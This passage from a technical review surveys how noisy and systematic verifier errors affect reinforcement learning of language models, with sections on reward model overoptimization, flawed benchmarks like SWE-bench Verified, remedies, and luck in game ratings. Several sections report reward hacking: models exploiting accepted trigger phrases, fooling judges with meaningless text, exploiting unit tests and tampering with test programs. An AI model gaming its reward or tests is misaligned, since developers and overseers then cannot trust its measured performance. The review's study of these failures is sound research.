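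Zhu and Kang also mixed wrong labels with correct ones. Average accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were, and the levels in between also lowered it. With 50% of the labels wrong, they tried five variants of GRPO, including the forward correction with the true error rates. None consistently beat ordinary GRPO, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on correct labels.

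Zhu and Kang's most realistic test used human errors in BIRD, a dataset that pairs questions about databases with SQL queries meant to answer them. They checked 600 examples and had to correct 372 (62%). They then trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on each version of the examples. Accuracy on a corrected test set was 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original examples than on the corrected ones. The loss was therefore not limited to Qwen models doing mathematics or to artificial errors.

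Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* that some models tolerate wrong labels much better than others. They took up to 2,048 problems and replaced a share of the correct answers with the model's most frequent wrong answer to each problem. With up to 30% of the labels wrong, most models did about as well as with clean ones. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% wrong. Llama models got worse once 50% were wrong, and so did Qwen models on puzzles about graphs (networks of points and links), which are rare in pretraining data.

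A model can learn from an answer key that is mostly wrong because each wrong entry rewards only one particular wrong answer. Suppose that 30% of the model's wrong answers to a problem match the faulty entry. J is then −0.3 on that problem and 1 on a problem with a correct entry. If 70% of entries are wrong, the average J is 0.3 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.09, which is still positive. If 90% are wrong, it is −0.17. The average is only a rough guide, because it assumes that what the model learns on one problem carries over to others.

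Whether what a model learns in training carries over to other problems seems to depend on pretraining. In a separate experiment, Rahman and colleagues trained models on eight mathematics problems with correct labels. A small Llama model came close to its highest training reward after 55 steps and gained 10.8 points on MATH-500. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps to get that close to its own highest reward and gained 29.7 points. Llama had apparently memorized the eight answers, while Qwen was still learning methods that worked on other problems. With noisy labels, Llama's training reward in mathematics rose at almost the same rate on correctly and incorrectly labeled problems.

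Llama's solutions were more varied than Qwen's, so a lack of variety does not explain this. The two models differed in what Rahman and colleagues call faithfulness, which is whether the written reasoning supports the final answer. In mathematics, Llama often reached the right answer through steps that didn't justify it, according to a language model used as a judge.

Rahman and colleagues then tried to supply what Llama lacked. They gave some versions of a 3-billion-parameter model extra pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematics, and trained some to imitate worked solutions with full reasoning. With 70% of the labels wrong, the model that had received both did best. They conclude that the worked solutions are the necessary part. But their results with noisy labels point more toward pretraining, because worked solutions alone brought no meaningful improvement, while extra pretraining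 followed by training on solutions without full reasoning brought a modest one.

Qwen's familiarity with MATH-500 also complicates these results, but Rahman and colleagues saw differences between models on science problems too. "Keeping its gains" is a weaker standard than Zhu and Kang's, since a model can improve on its starting point and still fall well short of the results of clean training.

### Errors redrawn on every attempt

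Wrong entries in an answer key stay wrong each time the model meets the problem. Plesner and colleagues studied errors that change. They trained Qwen3 8B, a newer Qwen model, on 374 short programming problems with three unit tests each. The reward was the share of tests passed, and the model wrote 16 programs per problem. The researchers reversed test results in four ways:

- each result separately
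- all three results for one program
- the results of one test for all 16 programs
- every result for the whole group

They drew new errors each time a problem came up, and measured the trained model on 90 other problems with the true test results.

Most of their runs reversed whole groups. The clean runs scored 0.890, averaged over two fixed points late in training. The noisy runs scored within one point of this at error rates of 5% to 20%, 1.4 points below it at 25%, and 2.0 points below it at 30%. These figures are uncertain because each setting had only three to six runs. At 20% noise, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and it leaves out the uncertainty from having only 90 test problems. Despite its title, the latest version of *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* says that the results do not establish a general tolerance threshold.

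Performance clearly dropped when noise exceeded 30%. The best score in each run averaged 0.900 with clean rewards, 0.817 at 40% noise and 0.599 at 50%. At 40%, pass@1 was about six points lower than with clean rewards, but pass@16 was the same. The noise made the model less reliable without reducing the range of problems it could solve.

The untrained model scored 0.487, so training improved it even at 50% noise, where the test results contain no information. This is probably because the researchers added no noise to the reward's penalty for programs in the wrong format. That penalty could account for about a quarter of the gain in the clean runs.

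How errors were grouped also affected the results. The next table gives the best scores at 10% noise, including those for GLM4 9B, a model from another Chinese developer.

| Which results were reversed together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean rewards) | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| The whole group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test for all programs | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All tests for one program | 0.864 | 0.866 |
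| Each result separately | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Lv and colleagues had assumed the opposite, and reversed whole groups because they expected errors on single rollouts to slow training slightly and have little effect on the final result. Most settings in the table were run only once or twice, but both models show the same pattern. It also fits the theory, in which separate errors make training more erratic. A verifier that judges each answer independently may therefore do more harm than the whole-group experiments suggest.

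Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with language-model judges that predicted whether each program would pass. Training with a 30-billion-parameter judge reached a best score of 0.871, compared with 0.900 with clean rewards. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704 and fell to 0.652 by the end of training. Both judges accepted over 90% of correct programs, but the smaller one accepted more incorrect ones. Each judge was used in only one run, and their errors differed in kind as well as number, so we can't tell from this comparison how accurate a judge needs to be.

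A short trial on multiple-choice science questions is even less conclusive. Clean training raised the score from 0.540 to 0.600, and the runs with 5% and 30% noise reached 0.604 and 0.603. Each setting had only one run, and clean training gained only six points, so a moderate loss from noise would be easy to miss.

### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in whether errors recurred, which rollouts they affected, what the model could do beforehand and how long training lasted.

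| Experiment | Errors | Starting model | Length of training | Loss against clean rewards, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues, 40% reversed | Whole groups, no problem repeated | Qwen2.5-7B | 150 steps, less than one pass through the problems | 3.8 |
| Shao and colleagues, coin flips | Single rollouts, redrawn | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 300 steps | 7.7 |
| Zhu and Kang, all labels wrong | Fixed | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 3 passes | 8.5 to 10.0 |
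| Zhu and Kang, SQL, 62% of examples faulty | Fixed | Five larger models | 10 passes | 5.7 to 12.1 |
| Plesner and colleagues, 20% reversed | Whole groups, redrawn | Qwen3 8B | About 33 passes | Under 1 |
| Plesner and colleagues, 40% reversed | Whole groups, redrawn | Qwen3 8B | At least 33 passes | 8.3 |

The number of passes matters because it determines whether errors can average out. In the experiment by Plesner and colleagues, each problem came up about 33 times. If a new random 20% of the verdicts is reversed on each pass, a problem will almost never get more wrong verdicts than right ones. If the same verdicts are reversed on every pass, one problem in five pushes the model in the wrong direction all 33 times. Lv and colleagues used 128 problems per step, so in 150 steps their model trained on at most 19,200 of the 57,000 problems and had no chance to memorize a wrong verdict on any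 of them.

Fixed errors are systematic in the sense defined earlier because they are tied to particular problems, even if a researcher chose those problems at random. Zhu and Kang's results therefore don't refute the "rate, not fate" prediction, which covers only random errors. A developer with a faulty answer key also can't assume that losses will be as small as those Plesner and colleagues measured. Zhu and Kang make a similar point about Lv and colleagues, arguing that verifiers in practice usually follow fixed rules and repeat their mistakes.

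The starting model determines how much of the gain depends on the verifier. When rewarding answers by coin flip, or for containing phrases from a list, produces most of the improvement, even a very noisy verifier will look adequate. The same noise may do much more harm when the model has to learn something it did not learn in pretraining, as with Llama in mathematics or Qwen on graph puzzles.

It is harder to tell whether the noisy runs would have caught up with more training. According to the theory, 40% noise requires at least five times as many steps, and none of these experiments extended its noisy runs that far. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* added rollouts per problem rather than steps, so it doesn't settle the question either. It used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics, with controlled rates of false positives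 and false negatives. The returns to extra rollouts diminished sharply.

The same study found that accuracy fell faster with false negatives than with false positives. Rad and colleagues found the opposite, but their model started at a low accuracy, so the two results do not necessarily conflict. Plesner and colleagues tried 25 combinations of the two error rates, but their design could not separate the effects of the two kinds of error. For each group of programs, they decided at random whether to turn all failures into passes and, independently, whether to turn all passes into failures. Either change alone gave every program in the group the same reward, so the model learned nothing about correctness from that group.

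## Systematic verifier errors: delay, plateau or collapse

The theory of random errors assumes that a verifier's error rates stay fixed. Systematic errors break this assumption, because training can make the feature that triggers them more or less common.

Suppose a verifier is perfect except that it accepts every answer containing a certain phrase. At the start, the phrase appears in 5% of both right and wrong answers, so the false positive rate is 5% and J is 0.95. Random errors at that rate would hardly slow learning. But answers with the phrase always earn a reward of 1, while answers without it average 0.2 if the model solves 20% of the problems. Training therefore makes the phrase more common. Once every answer contains it, the false positive rate is 1 and J is zero. Learning then stops, because all the rollouts in a group get the same reward.

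False negatives have the opposite effect. The model gets more reward when it avoids the feature that triggers them, so the errors disappear along with the feature.

### Errors planted in an arithmetic verifier

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues added errors of both kinds to a perfect verifier. The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check such problems exactly and generate as many as needed, so none was repeated. The main models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, trained for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, on 64 problems per step with four rollouts per problem. The table gives pass@1, in percent, on 500 new problems.

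| The verifier's error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Training curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 | Ideal |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 | Delay |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 | Delay |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 | Plateau |
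| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 | Collapse |
| Untrained model, for comparison | 20.6 | 16.2 | |

"Delay" means true performance lags behind the ideal run but ends up close to it. The label fits one of the random-error runs only loosely, since OLMo was still 13.5 points behind after 500 steps when the verifier rejected half of its right answers.

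Systematic false negatives did little lasting harm in most runs, even when they were very common at the start. In the most extreme case, the verifier rejected every answer written in English, so at first it rejected nearly all the right ones. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both models then got better at arithmetic. A model can recover this way only if it can avoid whatever triggers the rejection, so it can learn nothing in a domain where the verifier rejects every right answer.

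Accepting near misses was much worse. The false positive rate rose to almost 1 by about step 50. From then on, the rewards within nearly every group were identical, because the models had learned to get close to the answer and greater precision earned no extra reward. OLMo ended up solving 70.4% of problems at least once in 16 attempts (pass@16), down from 75.8% before training.

Egashira and colleagues then halved the accepted range by allowing near misses only above the right answer, or only below it. This verifier made fewer errors at the start, but the results were worse, especially for OLMo. The researchers suggest that a one-sided range teaches the model to overestimate or underestimate.

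The two keywords had different effects because each came with a different way of answering. With "Certainly", the model began with the word and then solved the problem mostly as before. It stopped improving because it was already getting the full reward. With "python", the model switched from a method that sometimes worked to writing something that looked like a program and making up the output, which almost never worked. For the sum above, it gave −33.054 instead of 79.637.

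These patterns held across three random seeds, with two other training algorithms, and in a shorter run with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. But the effect of an error also depended on the starting model. A small Qwen model already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python" during training, so that error had no effect on it.

### Conditional advantage

To explain why one trigger causes a plateau and another a collapse, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage. They take all the rollouts that contain the trigger t, a set called S, and average the advantages that a perfect verifier would have given them:

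C(t) = (1/|S|) · Σ A*(yᵢ), summed over the rollouts yᵢ in S

In the earlier group of eight rollouts with three correct, a perfect verifier gives each correct rollout an advantage of +1.29 and each wrong one −0.77. If a phrase appears in two correct rollouts and one wrong one, its conditional advantage is (1.29 + 1.29 − 0.77)/3, or about +0.60. If it appears only in wrong ones, its conditional advantage is −0.77. A positive value means answers with the phrase tend to be better than average.

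They measured this for three-word phrases in 10,240 of OLMo's answers, then ran about 60 training runs, each with a verifier that always accepted one of the phrases. Four of the runs show the pattern.

| Phrase | Share of answers at the start | Conditional advantage | Final true performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
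| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to a plateau, because training made both the phrases and sound arithmetic more common until every answer earned the reward. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. With "reason step by", for example, the model ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering. Rare phrases with a negative value disappeared, and training continued almost as it would have with a perfect verifier.

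A phrase that the verifier always accepts can still die out, probably because most groups don't contain it. When 5.9% of rollouts contain the phrase, 78% of groups of four have no rollout with it, and in those groups training reinforces correct solutions, which usually lack it. When 12.8% of rollouts contain it, 58% of groups have none.

The size of the bonus matters too. When the verifier accepted "python" answers only half the time, the models didn't exploit the error. Such answers then earn about 0.5 on average, which is less than the model earns by doing the arithmetic once it can solve more than half of the problems.

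J at the start of training does not predict these outcomes. It was near zero for the verifier that rejected English, yet that verifier caused only a delay. It was also higher for the one-sided near-miss verifier than for the two-sided one, even though the one-sided verifier did more damage. Conditional advantage predicts the outcomes better, but computing it requires a perfect verifier and a known trigger, and a developer with either could fix the error instead.

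Later work gives slightly more reason for hope about prediction. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained models to explain why a security policy had allowed or blocked a request. A program could compute exactly which features of the request mattered. One faulty verifier checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, so it did not penalize irrelevant ones. The model learned to add irrelevant features, in one case citing eight when three were enough. Its reward reached 0.94 while its true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. With an exact verifier, the true score rose to 0.87.

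Before training, they had measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations, and whether it scored too high or too low on average. These measurements and a short trial run predicted the kind of failure but not how much damage it would do. The test also required knowing the true scores.

In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) held the false positive rate fixed and found that outcomes depended on whether problems shared the same accepted wrong answer. They trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems with a verifier that accepted one wrong answer to each. Before training, wrong answers made up about 13% of the answers the verifier accepted. When each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, training cut this to 2.5%, because the other 63 problems rejected that answer and the model shares parameters across problems. When all 64 problems accepted the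 same wrong answer, none of them rejected it, and its share averaged 16%, though that average depends heavily on one run that collapsed. True accuracy was 84% instead of 97%.

### Over-optimizing a learned reward model

Well before RLVR, researchers had seen rewards rise while quality fell in models trained on human preferences. Asking people to judge every answer is too expensive, so developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer and use its scores as rewards.

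Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect without human judges. They treated the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the measure of true quality. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimized a language model against these and tracked the gold score.

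They measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence, which grows as the model's probabilities move away from their starting values, and used its square root, d. For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

For best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, it followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here α describes the initial gain, and β how quickly errors in the reward model reduce it. In both cases the true score rises, peaks and falls. The first formula peaks at log d = α/β − 1, where the gain is βd. At about 2.7 times that distance, the true score is back to its starting value. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to results for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

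Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they could be optimized against further before the true score fell. A larger language model started from a higher score and gained less, but its true score peaked at almost the same distance.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in true score to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were usually better in its training data, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Random error can't easily explain the decline. Suppose the reward is the true score X plus independent noise Z, and both are normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that each extra point of reward then brings, on average, Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z)) points of true score, or half a point if the variances are equal. Noise of this kind makes the true score rise more slowly, but on average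 it still rises with reward.

The same curve also appears in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula used for reinforcement learning fitted results from these methods with half the error of a quadratic curve.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) also accounts for the amount of preference data. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of K, the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K). Optimizing beyond K ≈ log M therefore brings no further gain and risks a decline. Going from a thousand to a million comparisons doubles log M, which raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula explained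 97% to 99% of the variation.

### Errors in real verifiers

Verifiers in common use make the same kinds of error. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) tested three widely used programs that compare mathematical answers by fixed rules. The answers they accepted were correct more than 99% of the time, but they also rejected 14% of correct answers on average, for instance when the model wrote "180 minutes" and the key had "3 hours". They rejected more correct answers from stronger models, whose answers to hard problems take more varied forms.

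Language models can recognize equivalent answers, but they are easier to fool than rules. Huang and colleagues further trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model as a verifier, which improved its accuracy on a fixed set of answers. But in reinforcement learning, the best checkpoint trained with this verifier averaged 55.6% on six mathematics tests, compared with 57.3% with the original model as verifier and 55.0% with rules alone. The model in training had found patterns that the improved verifier wrongly accepted. Meaningless text, such as empty characters, fooled every verifier they tested that writes out its reasoning. Verifiers that give only a verdict were much harder to fool.

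Gupta and Joshi describe more severe cases. With one judge, 94% of the trained model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

Unit tests fail in both directions. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 bugs from real Python projects, and a model passes a task if its fix passes tests that it can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%:

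- 35.5% had tests that demanded particular implementation details, such as a function name that the task never mentioned
- 18.8% had tests for features that the task didn't ask for
- 5.1% had other problems

That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark even if the other 362 are all sound. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed" and gives an earlier estimate of 5% to 10%.

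Most of these flaws are false negatives, but a model can get around some of them by remembering the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, it recalled in its written reasoning when the project had introduced a parameter that the tests required but the task didn't mention. Using such tests as rewards would reinforce recalling fixes instead of debugging.

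The tests also let bad fixes through. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review AI-written fixes that had passed. The maintainers would not have merged many of them, though maintainers can also reject code that works. Gupta and Joshi cite an automated search that, on 28.5% of sampled tasks, found a fix that was known to be wrong but still passed the tests. According to NeuronFeed, OpenAI later found serious flaws in about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, which it had recommended as a replacement.

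Recent frontier models exploit such gaps. Gupta and Joshi report exploit rates from 0% to 22.3% across 13 of these models on tool-use tasks graded by scripts. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites work in which coding agents given impossible tasks often exploited the tests. Reward hacking also appears during training. *Gaia2* (2026), which introduces a set of tasks for AI assistants, describes an agent that learned to fill its outputs with ever more complex code until the judge model wrongly accepted them.

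But a loophole doesn't always lead to hacking. In Zhang's experiment with leaky test suites, which Gupta and Joshi summarize, the faulty tests raised the training reward by about eight points and left accuracy on other tasks unchanged. The amount of wrongly rewarded code did not grow over 800 steps. In another experiment they describe, only two of eight models learned to tamper with a test program through reinforcement learning alone. When six models were first trained on examples, 1.2% of which contained the hack, two of them began hacking within 100 steps and their true performance collapsed.

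### What the remedies cost

**Better tests.** Careful review is expensive and misses many flaws. Three experts reviewed each of the 1,699 tasks considered for SWE-bench Verified and still missed the flaws described above. Language models write tests more cheaply, but Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which 61.9% of the repaired tests were defective and rejected the known correct solution. Targeted repairs look more promising. Fixing the 18 worst test suites in Zhang's experiment removed about half of the wrongly rewarded code. Closing loopholes in the tool-use graders cut hacking from 6.5% to 0.8% of cases without lowering the success rate.

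Which errors a developer fixes also matters. In the multiplication experiment, Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed the same number of errors, and true accuracy differed by as much as 38 points. They recommend starting with wrong answers that the model already gives to many different problems.

**Combining verifiers.** Huang and colleagues got their best result by checking answers with rules first and using a language model only on those the rules rejected. This gained 2.3 points over rules alone and added 25.7% to the training time. Combining verifiers this way reduces false negatives, but it accepts any wrong answer that either verifier would accept.

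Requiring both to agree has the opposite effect. If two judges each accept 20% of wrong answers and their errors are independent, only 4% get past both. But a trick that fools both judges still earns a reward every time, and training will reinforce it if the model produces it often enough. Language models tend to make the same mistakes, and Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine frontier judges are equivalent to about two independent votes.

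Egashira and colleagues alternated a faulty verifier with a perfect one. For errors that caused a plateau, using the perfect verifier on every tenth step turned the plateau into a delay. Preventing the "python" collapse required the perfect verifier on every second step. In most cases the model kept producing the trigger but also learned to give correct answers. The faulty verifier then accepted every response and provided no learning signal, so the model learned only on the steps with the perfect verifier.

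A developer can stop training early, near the peak, before true performance falls. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and did not raise the peak. Stopping early also gives up any further gains a better verifier could have produced. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained with a weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200, while one trained with a stronger judge had reached 0.316 and was still improving when the run ended.

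The harder problem is knowing when to stop. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyze a verifier that accepts every right answer and some wrong ones. Let p be the share of answers it accepts and q the share of those that are wrong. True performance is then p(1 − q), and it falls whenever

p · dq/dt > (1 − q) · dp/dt

For example, if the share of answers the verifier accepts (p) rises from 0.5 to 0.8 while the share of accepted answers that are wrong (q) rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the reward goes up by 0.3, but true performance drops from 0.40 to 0.32. The training record doesn't show this drop, because the rewards, and therefore the whole run, would be identical if every accepted answer were right. To detect it, someone has to check a sample of answers by other means.

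**Retraining the verifier.** Developers can also collect new human judgments on the model's latest answers and train a new reward model. If they split the same amount of optimization into k rounds, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts an extra gain of βd log k. With four rounds, the gain at the original peak would be about 2.4 times as large. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction. It assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first, which requires a fresh batch of comparisons every round.

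In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, retraining judges on strings that had fooled them cut the average number of false positives during training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses. A new search still found strings that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time.

**Auditing accepted answers.** Moya and colleagues instead checked some of the accepted answers during training and adjusted each update to make the known errors less likely. They tested this on a digit-replacement task where the verifier checked only the last two digits. The prompt contained a wrong answer with the right ending, and the small Qwen model had already seen examples of copying it. After ordinary GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. Training with checks on a quarter of the accepted answers raised the share of correct answers to 95.2%. The checks were free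 and always right in this experiment, but in most real work a developer would have to pay experts for them.

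## Chance in the outcome: what game ratings show

Luck can make a reward misleading even when the verifier is perfect, as when a poker player bets on the better hand and loses to the last card. One argument is that AI has little to gain where luck matters this much, because if the best people in a field are barely ahead of the average, there may not be much skill left to find. Games are a good test of this argument because they range from almost no luck to pure luck and have millions of recorded results.

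### How luck compresses ratings

The Elo system, which Arpad Elo developed for chess, gives each player a number, and the gap between two players predicts how often each will win. For a player who is D points ahead of the opponent, the expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. A lead of 100 points corresponds to a score of 64% and a lead of 200 points to 76%, as Edelkamp (2021) notes in *ELO System for Skat and Other Games of Chance*. Solving for D gives the lead that matches a given score:

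D = 400 · log₁₀(E / (1 − E))

After each game, a player's rating changes by k(S − E), where S is the actual result, E is the expected result, and k sets the size of the step. An upset therefore changes both players' ratings much more than an expected win does.

Now suppose that a coin toss decides a share c of all games and the rest are ordinary chess. A player who would score p in ordinary chess now scores

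c/2 + (1 − c)p

If c is three quarters, a perfect player who wins every real game scores 0.375 + 0.25, or 62.5%. That is a rating lead of about 89 points, and more skill cannot increase it. A player with a 200-point lead in ordinary chess would score 56.5%, which is a lead of about 45 points.

The coin tosses also make skill harder to detect. They shrink a player's margin over a 50% win rate to a quarter, so detecting it takes 16 times as many games. The calculation is the same as for random verifier errors, with 1 − c in place of Youden's J. This kind of luck slows learning but doesn't change its direction, because better play still wins more often.

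### Measuring luck in real games

*Skat and Poker* (2020), by three economists at Heidelberg University, uses the spread of players' ratings to measure how much luck a game contains. The economists rated the players in more than four million games of chess, poker and skat, a German card game for three. The standard deviation of the ratings was above 170 points for chess and at most 30 for poker and skat. To create a benchmark that was half luck, they replaced every other chess game with a coin toss, which lowered the standard deviation to 45. They concluded that poker and skat both depend mainly on luck, although German courts treat skat as a game of skill.

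By the formula above, coin tosses alone should reduce a 170-point lead to about 80 points, but the benchmark is 45. The rest of the drop probably comes from the rating method. In *Measuring Skill and Chance in Games*, an earlier version of the study, Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler (2017) started every player's rating at zero and chose the k that best predicted each game's results. The best k was 57 for chess, 11.7 for half-random chess and 4.9 for poker, because a rating should react less to a result that is mostly luck.

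With a small k, ratings move away from zero slowly. After 50 games, the rating of a somewhat better than average player has moved about 98% of the way to its correct value in chess, but only 57% in half-random chess and 30% in poker. Many players in the data had played far fewer than 50 games. Luck, however, also moves ratings away from zero, typically by about 15 points over 50 games for a perfectly average poker player. The ratings are good evidence that chess has less luck than poker, but they don't measure the exact share of luck in either game.

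Lambrecht (2020), in *Measuring skill and chance in different versions of Poker*, applied the method to two-player tournaments on the website PokerStars, in which the players continue until one of them has all the chips. He included only people who had played at least 25 of them. The next table gives his results along with the two chess figures. The last column shows how many games it takes before the edge of a player who is one standard deviation better equals two standard errors, a common threshold for telling skill from luck. Over n games, luck typically shifts a player's score by about 0.5/√n, so the number of games is

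n = 1/(E − ½)²

| Game | Standard deviation of ratings | Expected score of a player one standard deviation better | Games needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 170 | 72.7% | 20 |
| Chess, every other game a coin toss | 45 | 56.4% | 240 |
| Omaha, regular | 28.6 | 54.1% | 600 |
| Texas hold'em, regular | 22.9 | 53.3% | 900 |
| Omaha, fast | 6.7 | 51.0% | 10,000 |
| Texas hold'em, fast | 5.4 | 50.8% | 16,000 |
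| Texas hold'em, fast, higher stakes | 4.8 | 50.7% | 20,000 |

In the fast format, players start with 500 chips instead of 1,500 while the forced bets stay the same, and they have less time to think. Many tournaments end after a few hands, often with both players betting everything before seeing any shared cards. In regular hold'em, a player from the top 1% beats one from the bottom 1% in 66.9% of tournaments, but in the fast format this falls to 54.4%.

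Omaha has a wider spread than Texas hold'em, perhaps because players get four private cards instead of two and have more combinations to consider. The games at $3.50 and $60 have the same rules, but Lambrecht suggests that people confident enough to pay for higher stakes are also more alike in skill. If so, part of the difference between the last two rows comes from who was playing and not from luck in the game.

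The figures also depend on what counts as one game. The Gammon Press' *Comparing Games of Skill and Chance* (2014) compares one tournament game of chess with a 25-point backgammon match because they take about the same time. It then counts the steps in skill from a beginner to the world's best player, where the player at each step beats the player one step below 75% of the time. Its rough guesses are 40 steps for Go, 14 for chess, and 8 for both backgammon and no-limit hold'em, which puts poker much closer to chess than the Heidelberg ratings do. Longer contests favor the better player because luck averages out. By the table's figures, a match of about 85 regular hold'em tournaments would test skill as well as one game of chess.

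Professional poker players rely on this averaging. Duersch and colleagues explain that online professionals play many hours a day, often at several tables at once, and look for weak opponents. In their poker data, the average rating gap between opponents was about five standard deviations, compared with one or two in most of the other games.

### Detecting small improvements

The Heidelberg release gives a much lower number than the table, about a hundred games for skill to prevail in poker. Its standard is weaker, requiring only a 75% chance that the better player has won more games than the opponent. A threshold of two standard errors takes about nine times as many games.

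A developer training or testing a program often wants to detect differences much smaller than one standard deviation. Chess engines improve mainly through changes worth a few Elo points each. A 5-point advantage corresponds to a score of 50.7%, so without draws it would take about 19,000 games to reach two standard errors. If nearly half the games are drawn, the results vary less and about 10,000 games are enough. Both figures are far above the 900 games for regular hold'em in the table, even though chess involves much less luck. The number of games needed depends on the size of the improvement relative to the luck, and late in development most improvements are small.

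Engine developers can play fewer games by stopping each test as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Stockfish, a leading open-source engine, does this with a testing system called Fishtest, and the project's *Fishtest Mathematics* describes the method. The tester chooses two hypotheses, for example that a change adds no points and that it adds 5. As games finish, the program calculates how much more likely the results would be under one hypothesis than under the other, and it stops the test when this ratio passes an upper or lower limit.

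*Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, a guide to the method, includes a test that ended after 4,186 games. The new version won 1,197, lost 1,030 and drew the rest, which corresponds to a lead of about 14 rating points. By then the results were about 18 times as likely if the change added 5 points as if it added nothing. The test ended fairly early because the change added more than 5 points. A change worth between 0 and 5 points can take many more games to test.

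This is practical only because engines can play each other without supervision and using few resources. Two grandmasters could not realistically play 4,186 games to find out whether a new opening is worth 14 points.

### How programs mastered backgammon and poker

If luck prevented AI systems from becoming strong, they should have done badly at backgammon and poker. In fact, backgammon was one of the first great successes of self-play. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro of IBM built TD-Gammon, a neural network that estimates the expected result of any position. The network played both sides of each game and always chose the move with the best estimate. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, gives the rule for adjusting its parameters w after each move:

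Δw = α(Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) · Σₖ λ^(t−k) ∇Yₖ

Here Yₜ is the estimate at move t, α is the learning rate, and the sum runs over all positions so far. The rule moves earlier estimates toward the newest one, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, determines how quickly the effect fades for positions further back. When the game ends, the actual result replaces Yₜ₊₁. If a good position turns bad after an unlucky roll, the network lowers its estimate of that position a little, and over many games the good and bad rolls average out.

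The first version of TD-Gammon lost by about a quarter of a point per game in 51 games against top players in 1991. Version 2.1, trained on about 1.5 million games, lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. Forty games are too few to tell who was better. Robertie thought the program was within a few hundredths of a point per game of the best humans, but luck would typically shift a 40-game average by about 0.16 points per game, even if every game were worth only one point.

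Stronger evidence comes from rollouts, in which a program plays out each candidate move thousands of times with different dice. If each game is worth one point and the program plays 10,000 games from each of two positions, the difference between their averages has a standard error of about 0.014 points. A rollout can therefore reveal mistakes too small for a human to detect by playing. For 30 years, experts had agreed on a risky move called slotting for certain opening rolls. A different move scored better in TD-Gammon's rollouts, a few top players tried it with success, and slotting almost disappeared from tournaments. A rollout's accuracy depends on how well the program plays the rest of the game, but experts had found rollouts reliable even from weaker programs.

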